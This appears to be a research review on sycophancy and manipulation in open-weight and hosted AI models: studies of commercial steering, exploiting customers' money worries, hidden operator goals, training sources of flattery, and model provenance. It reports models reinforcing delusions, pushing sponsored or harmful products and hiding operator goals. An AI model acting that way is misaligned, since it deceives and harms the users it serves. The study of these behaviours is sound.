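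| Average score per turn | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt praise or sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's praise was somewhat stronger through the API than in the app, but with only 14 conversations in each condition, the difference is well within the margin of error. GPT-5's praise was about equal in both. The differences in GPT-4o's other behaviour are harder to attribute to chance. Through the API, it reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly and almost never suggested outside help. After about 15 turns, however, it was reinforcing delusions and escalating the conversation about as much in the app as through the API.

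The two studies are compatible. Kirgis and colleagues counted open praise over a long conversation, while Klem and Peters mostly measured whether a single reply avoided criticizing the user. A company could tell its model to stop praising users effusively and still have an app that rarely tells them they were wrong. The models also differed, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT repeatedly in the months between the studies.

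A person who switches from an app to the bare weights therefore can't assume that the model will be more honest. They lose any company instructions to be friendly, but also any to be careful with someone in distress.

### An operator with something to sell

The product layer matters more when the operator wants something from the user. ChatGPT's advertising runs on a system separate from the one that writes its answers, but a business that builds its own assistant can put its commercial goals in the system prompt. Two experiments with open-weight models among those tested show what happens when it does.

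Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated and extended experiments by Wu and colleagues. They told each model that it was a booking assistant for a flight website with sponsorship agreements, and a simulated customer asked for help getting to Mumbai. The model saw two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700.

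Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, compared with 53.0% for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models ranged from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. These rates come from GPT-4o's grading of the replies. When a smaller OpenAI model graded the same replies, the open models' average was 71%.

The researchers then tried adding a short request to the customer's message.

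| What the customer added | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

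The table may not account for most of the effect, despite the paper's title. The customer also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well on the open models without a table. Even so, a customer can override a mild commercial instruction by saying what they want in one sentence. The customer's request also worked better than a well-meant instruction from the operator. When Maier and colleagues wrote a system instruction telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer's interests, the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time, down from 45%.

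This defence works only if customers suspect a problem and think to ask, and they can compare only the flights that the operator lets the model see. Some customers are also unable to shop around. In another test, the system prompt told the model to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and the customer described being in financial trouble. The open models named a lender or this kind of loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. These counts include warnings about the loans, though a hand check of 30 replies suggested that warnings were rare.

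### Turning a customer's weakness into a sales argument

Recommending a sponsor's flight is biased advice, but it isn't necessarily manipulation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an assistant will use a customer's distress or lack of money as a reason to do what the operator wants, which is closer to manipulation as researchers in this field define it.

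The study's 540 scenarios each describe an everyday decision with two options. Every model was first asked what it would recommend with no goal from the operator. The study kept a scenario only if the model chose the same option at least 80% of the time, and then made the other option the operator's goal. In one scenario, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. After the operator told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

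Nine of the 15 models had open weights. When given no goal, these nine steered customers toward the second option in 13.9% of replies. This rose to 54.1% when the operator plainly stated a goal, and to 69.3% when the operator also promised the model points for success and asked it to consider the customer's fears. Three of the nine were versions of OLMo-2, a fully open model whose training data is published, and they were no less compliant, pushing the stated goal in 57% to 66% of replies.

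To find out whether the models were exploiting weakness in particular, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who disclosed a vulnerability with otherwise identical customers who stated the opposite, such as that money was not an issue. Their measure is

τ = (V_goal − V_none) − (C_goal − C_none)

V is the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as leverage when the customer is vulnerable, and C is the same share for the matched customer who is not. The subscripts show whether the operator set a goal. A positive τ means the goal increased this share more for vulnerable customers than for matched ones.

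For the open models with a plainly stated goal, τ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for anxious ones. Having nobody to talk to made no difference, and the models were slightly less likely to take advantage of customers who said they didn't understand the subject. Of all 15 models, 14 pushed the operator's goal and 12 exploited distress or money worries.

The exception was a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction, whereas Google's three Gemini models did so in 86% to 91% of replies when the goal was plainly stated. Developers can evidently train a model to resist this kind of instruction. Such training protects customers from operators, but it matters much less to a person who is their own operator.

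The experiment used single replies in invented scenarios, and other language models did most of the grading. The goals always opposed the model's own recommendation, so the experiment represents an operator whose interests conflict with the customer's. It did not test whether customers would follow the advice. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that did. In that experiment, GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds that people chose the worse option by a factor of five to eight, and participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

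### Who can read the instructions

In both experiments, downloadable models served whoever wrote the system prompt. The customer gains nothing from the weights being public, because the instructions are on the company's server.

The customer also cannot reliably tell from the conversation whether such instructions exist. Jiang and colleagues trained software to recognize replies that exploited a customer's disclosure, and it was right 83% of the time when it could read both the customer's message and the reply. Determining whether the operator was responsible was much harder, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the operator had also told the model to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, two human annotators identified the source correctly in 56% and 66% of cases, while guessing would be right about half the time. The software did no better on the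 same cases. Training it on examples of hidden goals helped considerably, but a customer would still need access to the software.

A person who runs a model alone doesn't face this problem, because they write the system prompt or can at least read the one that came with the program. If the prompt doesn't mention a sponsor, the model has none to favour. This may be the clearest benefit of self-hosting after avoiding live feedback, and it doesn't depend on the model being especially honest.

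Only the person who controls the prompt gets the benefit, so an employee using an assistant on their employer's server does not. Self-hosters who don't check the default instructions that came with the program are trusting whoever wrote those instructions.

Self-hosters can't detect a tendency in a model's weights by reading the prompt. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the open models steered customers away from their usual recommendation in about one reply in seven even when given no goal. A self-hoster can also create the problem by asking the model to be a devoted friend who always takes their side.

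### Hosted models that change and files that don't

A company can also replace a model without changing its name. For three months from April 24, 2026, for example, DeepSeek's API sent requests for two older models, "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", to V4-Flash. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) used both names and reports that they led to the same model.

On July 31, DeepSeek changed V4-Flash too. According to DeepSeek's change log (2026), the new version has the same structure and size but went through post-training again, the stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds to people. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4 Flash API into public beta* (2026) reported that the update applied only to the V4-Flash API, not the app or website. The app and the API can therefore behave differently even when neither has a new system prompt. The update came after Klem and Peters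 had finished, so it can't explain their DeepSeek result. People who had downloaded the April weights kept them and could choose whether to download the July version.

DeepSeek announced its change, but OpenAI's documentation did not tell developers how much GPT-5's behaviour toward vulnerable people had changed. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5's API with results from mid-August, when the team whose benchmark they had adapted ran the same prompts. In August, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful ones about tenfold. By October the proportions had reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, which makes it less likely that a difference in the tests was responsible. OpenAI's documentation did warn developers that the endpoint tested points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using.

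That change was an improvement, and a person with a frozen copy of the August model would not have received it. But researchers who had published their August results would have been describing a product that no longer existed. Klem and Peters nearly had the same problem when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on May 5, between their two rounds of data collection. They had to reprogram their software to select the old model.

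In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) studied how such changes affect AI agents on public forums. They gave each model a post and a comment challenging it, and recorded how often the model declined to answer the challenge. The "opus" setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line tool, selects the current version of Claude Opus. On one forum about building computers, the version it selected declined 32% of the time, compared with 7% for another version the researchers specified by name.

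The paper presents the 25-point gap as an effect of a silent version change, but its own breakdown attributes only about 2.5 points to the model version. It attributes about 12.5 points to the software around the model and about 10 to the tool's default system prompt. These figures are approximate because each is based on 40 cases, and the gap nearly disappeared on a second platform.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, differed by 27.9 points when the researchers accessed them directly through the API. Customers choose between these models by name, but if a company swapped one for the other under the same label, behaviour could shift by that much without customers being told.

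Zhang and colleagues also found that all the closed models they tested declined more often when they could see the challenge than when it was hidden, while the open models did the reverse or showed no clear difference. Size, rather than open weights, could explain this, since the open models had 7 to 20 billion parameters and the researchers estimate that the closed Claude models have well over 200 billion. The test is also strange, because in the "hidden" condition the researchers removed the challenge and asked the model to respond to a comment it had not read, and declining to argue on a forum has little to do with manipulation.

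Keeping the same weights file does not guarantee that a model run at home will keep behaving the same way. The breakdown of the Claude result suggests that the surrounding software and instructions can matter more than the model version. A self-hoster who wants the same behaviour next year has to keep the weights, the system prompt, the template and the program that runs the model, none of which they could keep on a hosted service.

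## What a downloaded model has already learned before anyone runs it

Someone who runs a downloaded model without changing its weights, system prompt or software also keeps whatever flattery the developer trained into it. The weights result from every training choice, from the texts the developer collected to the replies it rewarded, so the benefit of running a model locally depends partly on when the model becomes sycophantic.

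### When sycophancy appears in training

Outsiders usually see only a finished model, but the developers of SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion) published checkpoints from each stage of training. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on all of these checkpoints.

SycEval asks mathematics and medical questions, pushes back on the answers, and records how often the model abandons a correct one. In the Perez test, a user describes their beliefs and asks which of two positions is right. The score is how often the model takes the user's side, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT covers personal advice and measures the same kinds of social sycophancy as Klem and Peters' comparison of apps with APIs.

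These are the sycophancy scores, in percent, for the two larger models:

| Test | Model | Pre-training | After SFT | After preference alignment | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
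| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine combinations of model and test, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was already at least 92% of its score after preference alignment. Preference alignment raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average, and never for SmolLM3.

SFT had its largest effect on social sycophancy, which rose by 27 to 35 points in the three models. On factual questions, the pre-trained models were sycophantic most often, and SFT reduced this, though pre-trained models also produce many malformed replies, so their scores are less reliable. SmolLM3 is a partial exception because an extra stage before SFT had lowered its rate of abandoning correct answers to 24.5%, and SFT raised it again to 53.4%.

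The 92% figure somewhat overstates how early agreement with opinions develops, because a neutral model would score 50% on the Perez test. Measured from 50%, OLMo 3 had still developed about two-thirds of its final tendency to side with the user by the end of SFT.

### Which training data might be responsible

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source inside the models. They gave each model pairs of answers to the same question, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes text. The average difference between the two gives a direction associated with agreement:

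v = average of (a_agree − a_disagree)

They scored each training example x by how far its activations lay along this direction, compared with the average example:

s(x) = (a(x) − a_mean) · v / |v|

To check whether the direction affected behaviour, they added it to the activations while the models answered 20 test prompts. Sycophancy rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3. In OLMo 3, adding the direction barely changed sycophancy, from 27.2 to 28.0, but subtracting it lowered the score to 16.2.

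SFT examples and preference examples had broadly similar average scores, but the developers used about 7 times as many SFT examples as preference examples for Tülu 3, 17 times as many for OLMo 3 and 43 times as many for SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets. Many of these datasets involved personas, named characters and words like "glad" and "pleased", while the lowest-scoring ones were drier and more factual.

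This analysis identifies texts that may have contributed to the model's tendency to agree, but doesn't prove that they did. A high score means that a text resembles agreement in the model's internal representation, and establishing cause would require training a model without that text. Counting examples also assumes that one answer to imitate influences the model as much as one preference pair. The preferred replies scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so preference alignment does push toward agreement, even if it does so less often.

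Preferences may also enter through the SFT data. Stronger models, already trained on human preferences, wrote many of the example answers. A small model that imitates those answers could pick up the effects of that training before it has had any preference training of its own. Yang and colleagues cannot measure this because the stronger models' training records are secret.

### How this fits with the GPT-4o episode

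Researchers usually attribute chatbots' agreeableness to preference alignment. Batzner and colleagues trace this explanation to work by Perez and colleagues in 2022, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) restates it. Human raters tend to prefer polite, validating replies, so a reward model trained on their choices scores those replies higher, and the chatbot learns to produce them. This explanation is plausible, but Yang and colleagues found that researchers had often repeated it without testing earlier checkpoints.

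OpenAI reported that a late reward based on users' ratings probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic. This does not contradict the result for the three open models, which learned from fixed sets of preference pairs and had no such signal from live users.

After preference alignment, OLMo 3's developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which relies on automatic checks of answers instead of human ratings. During this stage, the model's tendency to side with the user's opinions rose by 11.7 points, more than in SFT and preference alignment combined. Yang and colleagues do not explain why. So even if a developer avoided user ratings, a person choosing a model to run at home can't assume that it is honest.

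### Training a model to be warm

The persona datasets' high scores suggest that a friendly style may come with sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They then used SFT on the rewritten conversations to train GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

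The warm models' error rate on questions with checkable answers was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user said they were sad. In one example, the original model corrected a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat, while the warm version sympathized and agreed.

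The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone does not explain the errors. The warm replies were also shorter, but the average effect only fell to 6.99 points after adjusting for length.

Standard tests would mostly have missed the change. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on mathematics and general knowledge, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Someone who chooses a model by its benchmark scores could easily download a warm, less accurate one without knowing it.

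The experiment used a simple method that many makers of companion apps could copy. A large developer might do better by training on examples that are both warm and honest, such as replies from skilled therapists, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that warmth always reduces accuracy. When they asked for warmth in the system prompt instead, the effects were similar but smaller and less consistent. A self-hoster who tells a neutral model to be a caring friend may therefore make it less accurate without retraining it.

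### Open developers also compete for approval

Developers that publish weights can want a popular model as much as any other company does. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The launch statement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena. Visitors to that website compare replies from two models and vote for the one they prefer.

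That version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* notes that it was a variant optimized for conversation, not the model Meta had released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the downloadable model to the ranking.

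By April 12 the downloadable model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models on the site had nearly the same score, so the fall was smaller than the change in rank suggests.

The votes do not show how much flattery contributed. A comment in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter gave "Start by praising the user" as the way to win, but it was a joke about the replies, not a measurement. The episode does establish that an open developer tuned a model for human approval and advertised the result. Meta kept the most heavily tuned version to itself, so such tuning need not reach the people who download the weights. The next open developer might release the version that people prefer.

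### How open and closed models compare

Open models generally do no better than closed ones on manipulation tests, which suggests that publishing weights doesn't make developers less inclined to build manipulative models.

DarkBench, published in March 2025, is the oldest of these comparisons. Kran and colleagues wrote 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of undesirable behaviour, including user retention and brand bias (favouring the developer's products). On average, the 14 models tested showed such behaviour in 48% of conversations.

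| Models | All six categories | User retention | Brand bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four closed | 30–36% | 41–84% | 10–22% |
| Google, three closed | 48–56% | 78–91% | 25–41% |
| OpenAI, four closed | 48–61% | 65–95% | 31–64% |
| Meta and Mistral, three open | 56–61% | 65–97% | 1–26% |

The open models did worst as a group, partly because one category measures willingness to produce harmful content, which isn't manipulation of the user. Without that category, the gap between the open and closed averages narrows from 13 points to 9. Closed developers differ from one another by more than that.

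Llama 3 70B, an open model, had the highest score for user retention, at 97%. It would cultivate a friendship with someone running it on a private machine, even though nobody there was counting return visits. But the prompts invited this behaviour, so the score does not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. All of the models tested are now well out of date.

CogManip, from June 2026, covers newer models. Yue and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated conversations with each one, and GPT-4o scored them for manipulation out of 150. Four models averaged above 30: Google's closed Gemini-3.1-pro, the open-weight Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus. Two older open-weight models, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored lower, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

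Capability predicted the scores better than openness did. LMArena's voters ranked the four high scorers among the five most capable models in the study, along with GPT-5.4. The scores may partly reflect obedience, since the scenarios included a hidden instruction stating the assistant's main objective. GPT-4o read each model's private reasoning as well as its replies, so a model could score highly for a plan the user never saw.

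Yue and colleagues also tested whether a better instruction helps. They told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. On a ten-point scale, its scores fell by 1.41 for encouraging dependency and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. Some subtler strategies, such as obfuscation, became more common, but the simulated user resisted better overall.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment on assistants with a hidden sales goal fits the same pattern, because the closed models ranged from almost never pushing the goal to pushing it far more often than the open models did on average.

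Any ranking of models also depends on the wording of the test. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 controlled exchanges with 11 frontier models. They compared how each model responded when a user asserted the opposite answer ("it's B") and when the user only challenged its answer ("are you sure?"). The models' rankings in the two cases were almost unrelated, so a model that stands firm in the first case may give way in the second.

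There is little evidence about the newest open models. Klem and Peters tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found it more sycophantic through the API than in DeepSeek's app. Nobody seems to have published comparable results on manipulation for Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max or GLM 5.3, all released in July or August 2026.

### What fits on a home computer

Most people could not run those models anyway. *RealCLI* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with people, lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen3.8 Max at 2.4 trillion. Even at four bits each, Kimi K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, includes models closer to the size a home computer can hold, such as Gemma 4 with 12 or 31 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 or 27 billion. At four bits each, the weights of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 take up about 15.5 gigabytes.

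Most self-hosters therefore need to know how small models behave. Some evidence favours these models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes tests of 12 models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic, apparently because they were better at working out what the user believed. Yue and colleagues' link between capability and manipulation also favours small models, though GPT-5.4 shows that training can break that link.

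Small models still often defer to users who push back. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model abandoned correct answers about 42% and 43% of the time when a user pushed back. When the same pushback followed a wrong answer, they switched to the correct one only 12.5% and 14% of the time. Switching to the right answer is harder than switching away from it because there are many wrong answers, but pushback still mostly made these models' answers worse.

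Small models can also be very sycophantic about personal quarrels. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, worked mainly with open models of about 8 billion parameters. Before any correction, the models sided with the user in 75% of Reddit quarrels where the forum had judged the user to be wrong. When the researchers presented a quarrel from each person's side, the models cleared both people 62.9% of the time.

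A model's sycophancy may also depend on the language of the conversation. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters in 38 languages. In widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, the models preferred the sycophantic reply 21% to 37% of the time. In five languages that chatbot training mostly leaves out, including Khmer and Lao, the rate was 35% to 57%.

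Model size did not explain the differences. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages, were both hardly more sycophantic in less common languages such as Hindi and Tamil than in widely used ones. But in the five languages its training had not covered, Sarvam-M's sycophancy rose by 36 points, the largest increase of all.

Shah and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prewritten replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing, rather than having the models write their own. A model that understood nothing might rate the agreeing reply as more probable about half the time, so many of the rates for the five neglected languages could reflect confusion more than flattery. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the worst cases, in which several models rated agreement with dangerous statements as more probable over 70% of the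 time.

### Whether shrinking a model changes its behaviour

Home users often run a quantized file, which may not behave exactly like the model that researchers tested. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) measured how quantization affects social bias. They asked three small open models 12,148 questions whose correct answer was always "unknown", such as which of two people was at fault when the text didn't say. They counted the questions on which a model never gave a stereotyped answer at 16 bits but did after quantization.

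| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

Almost nothing changed at 8 bits, and the changes were small at 4 bits, a common choice for home use. At 3 bits, the models lost part of their trained habit of answering "unknown", which fell from 76% to 63% of answers.

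Rath and Maliakkal argue that the usual quality check, perplexity (how well a model predicts text), misses these changes. That is fair for Mistral at 4 bits, where perplexity rose by only 2.8%, but less so for Phi, where anyone checking would notice the rises of 10.5% at 4 bits and 83% at 3 bits.

This result concerns bias, so it does not show whether quantization would increase or reduce sycophancy. Quantization seems to disturb learned behaviour generally. Questions that had always produced a stereotyped answer at 16 bits did so less often at 3 bits. If SFT taught a model to validate people, heavy quantization might weaken that habit, but it might equally weaken the model's resistance to pushback on facts. Comparisons of file formats do not settle this. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), for example, compares formats for the program llama.cpp on mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following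 and truthfulness. Until someone tests sycophancy in the same way, the safest assumption is that an 8-bit file behaves much like the original and a 3-bit file may not.

### Weights that stay as they were

A model on a private disk cannot drift toward engagement, and any weaknesses a user finds will stay the same. But the model also misses later corrections, such as the improvement in how GPT-5 responded to vulnerable people. Self-hosters have to find and install a corrected model, if anyone makes one.

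People who download a model can also retrain it to be less sycophantic, though few home users have the skill or equipment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a model list the other people affected by a user's question, write several possible replies and judge which ones each person would find unacceptable. They then trained the model to prefer replies that everyone could accept. Its rate of siding with users whom a forum had judged wrong fell from 75% to 34%. Training examples produced with an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter model, so one group's work can help others.

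Most people who run a local model will eventually replace it with a newer release and accept another round of the developer's choices. GLM 5.3's gains over GLM 5.2, for example, come from post-training, which can make a model better at programming and also change how readily it agrees with the user.

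## Where a fine-tuned model comes from and what its record can prove

People looking for a new local model often download a file that the original developer did not make. The main place to find local models is Hugging Face, a website where anyone with an account can upload a model, including a modified copy of someone else's. How such a model behaves toward its user can depend on changes made by several strangers, and the user can find out what they did only if they wrote it down.

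*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies derive directly from it. Two of the fine-tunes have descendants, and the tree contains 147 models over five generations. Someone who downloads a model from the latest generation gets the effects of IBM's training choices and those of everyone in between.

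### From the developer's weights to a laptop

Suppose someone uses a program such as LM Studio to download a chat model for creative writing. A company trained the base model, and a hobbyist fine-tuned it on conversations. Someone else merged that fine-tune with two others, combining their weights into a single model, for example by averaging them. Another person quantized the result to four bits.

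| Step | What the record usually includes | What is often missing | Who could have changed the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, size, licence, test scores | The training data | The developer |
| Fine-tune | A tag naming the parent model | The training examples and who or what wrote them | The fine-tuner, and whoever made the dataset |
| Merge | Tags naming the parents | How each parent was made | The maker of any parent, and the person who combined them |
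| Quantized copy | A parent tag and the number of bits | Any test of behaviour after quantization | The person who converted the file |
| Download tool | The file's name and source | Why the tool offers this copy first | The tool's makers, through default settings and templates |
| User's computer | The file | Its history, if someone has renamed or copied it | The user, or other software with access to the disk |

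Most of this record is self-reported. Uploaders add the tags that name a parent model, and Laufer and colleagues built their trees from those tags. A model without a tag may have no parent, or its uploader may have left the tag out, so nobody knows how many parent tags are missing.

The number of models descended from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, depends heavily on which tags are counted. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, but over 200,000 models when it included every one tagged with the name. By the end of November the number of derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's latest figures. It also reports that in September software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (the pages that hold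 models, datasets or apps), so some of the unknown contributors in a model's chain of descent are not people.

Knowing who released a model doesn't settle where it came from either. Most open models with over 100 billion parameters that US organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese account of Hugging Face's data. The adaptations included fine-tuning, as well as quantization and conversion for particular chips, neither of which is meant to change how a model behaves.

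### The people who repackage models

Merging is the rarest of these steps. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues examined Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). Among the most popular models, merged ones received 1.3% of downloads in 2025, and quantized ones received 12.2%.

A few accounts do much of the repackaging. Among models created in the last year of Longpre and colleagues' data, three accounts that mainly convert other people's models into more efficient formats received over 22% of downloads. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. By summer 2026, the community account Unsloth, which publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation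 Research.

The owners of these accounts have reputations to protect, and many users would notice a badly broken file. But someone who took over a popular account could replace the files that a large share of home users download, without needing access to the original developer's systems.

### How few models most people use

Hugging Face had 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026, 2.96 million by the end of July and more than three million by December. 华尔街见闻 reports that, as of July, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

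An earlier and more widely repeated figure is probably wrong. Hugging Face's March report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models, and Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeats that about 200 models receive nearly half. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for 2,875 models, each of which was among the top 200 in at least one week. Someone seems to have confused the size of the weekly list with the total number of models that appeared on it.

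Downloads are also only a rough guide to which chatbots people use. The figures include image generators and text classifiers, and automated systems download some models repeatedly. Among downloads of models whose size is known, 83% are of models with under a billion parameters, which are smaller than the chatbots most home users would choose.

Concentration makes checking easier, since one careful test of a popular file helps everyone who uses it. But a fine-tune with 150 downloads may never get such a test, and its users have nobody else's experience to rely on.

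### What makers choose to disclose

The main document for a model is its model card, a page where its maker can describe the model's training, uses and risks. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models, and half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Models that belonged to a family tree almost always had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had cards whose wording suggested that software had generated the text.

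A derivative's licence can also differ from its parent's. Laufer and colleagues compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that 15% had changed, usually toward fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits some uses, including sexual chatbots. When a derivative's maker replaced it, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. Changes like this may violate the original terms, and someone who reads only the derivative's card would not know that the original developer had prohibited any uses.

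Training data is the largest gap in the record. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, those with published training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Open Source Initiative argues that without the data and code, the original developer's decisions become defaults for everyone downstream. This applies to sycophancy too, because a hobbyist who builds on a model can't check the example answers used in its supervised fine-tuning for flattery if they are secret.

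Even an honest and complete model card contains only what its maker knew, so someone who never tested a fine-tune for sycophancy has no sycophancy results to report.

### What a hash or a signature establishes

A cryptographic hash can help a user check that the file on their disk is the one the maker described, which documentation alone does not establish. The hash is a short string computed from the entire contents of a file. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. If the hash of the user's copy matches the one the maker published, the download is intact.

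The comparison is only as trustworthy as the place where the user found the hash. If the hash was on the same page as the file, someone who had taken over the account could have replaced both. A digital signature reduces this problem. The maker signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The user still has to know that the public key belongs to the maker.

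Neither method covers anything that happened before signing. A maker can sign a manipulative model, and the signature will be perfectly valid.

Signatures also don't carry over from one step to the next. Quantization rewrites the weights, which changes the file's hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever quantized the model can sign the new file, but that signature shows only who released it, not that it came from the weights they named. To check that, someone would have to repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results.

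### Testing which model a file descends from

Researchers can also try to identify a model's parent from its behaviour. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so its outputs still resemble the parent's, even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this resemblance to test whether one model derives from another, without access to either model's weights or training records.

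They give both models the same short, random prompts and compare the next token (a word or fragment of a word) that each considers most likely. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete in the same way. The similarity between a suspected parent f and a possible descendant g is the proportion of T prompts on which they agree:

μ = (number of prompts where f and g give the same token) / T

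No fixed value of μ proves descent, because unrelated models also agree fairly often. Nikolić and colleagues therefore calculate μ for several control models known to be unrelated. In an invented example, a downloaded model agrees with its suspected parent on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 450. The model counts as a descendant only if it agrees with the suspected parent more often than with any control, by a margin too large for chance to explain.

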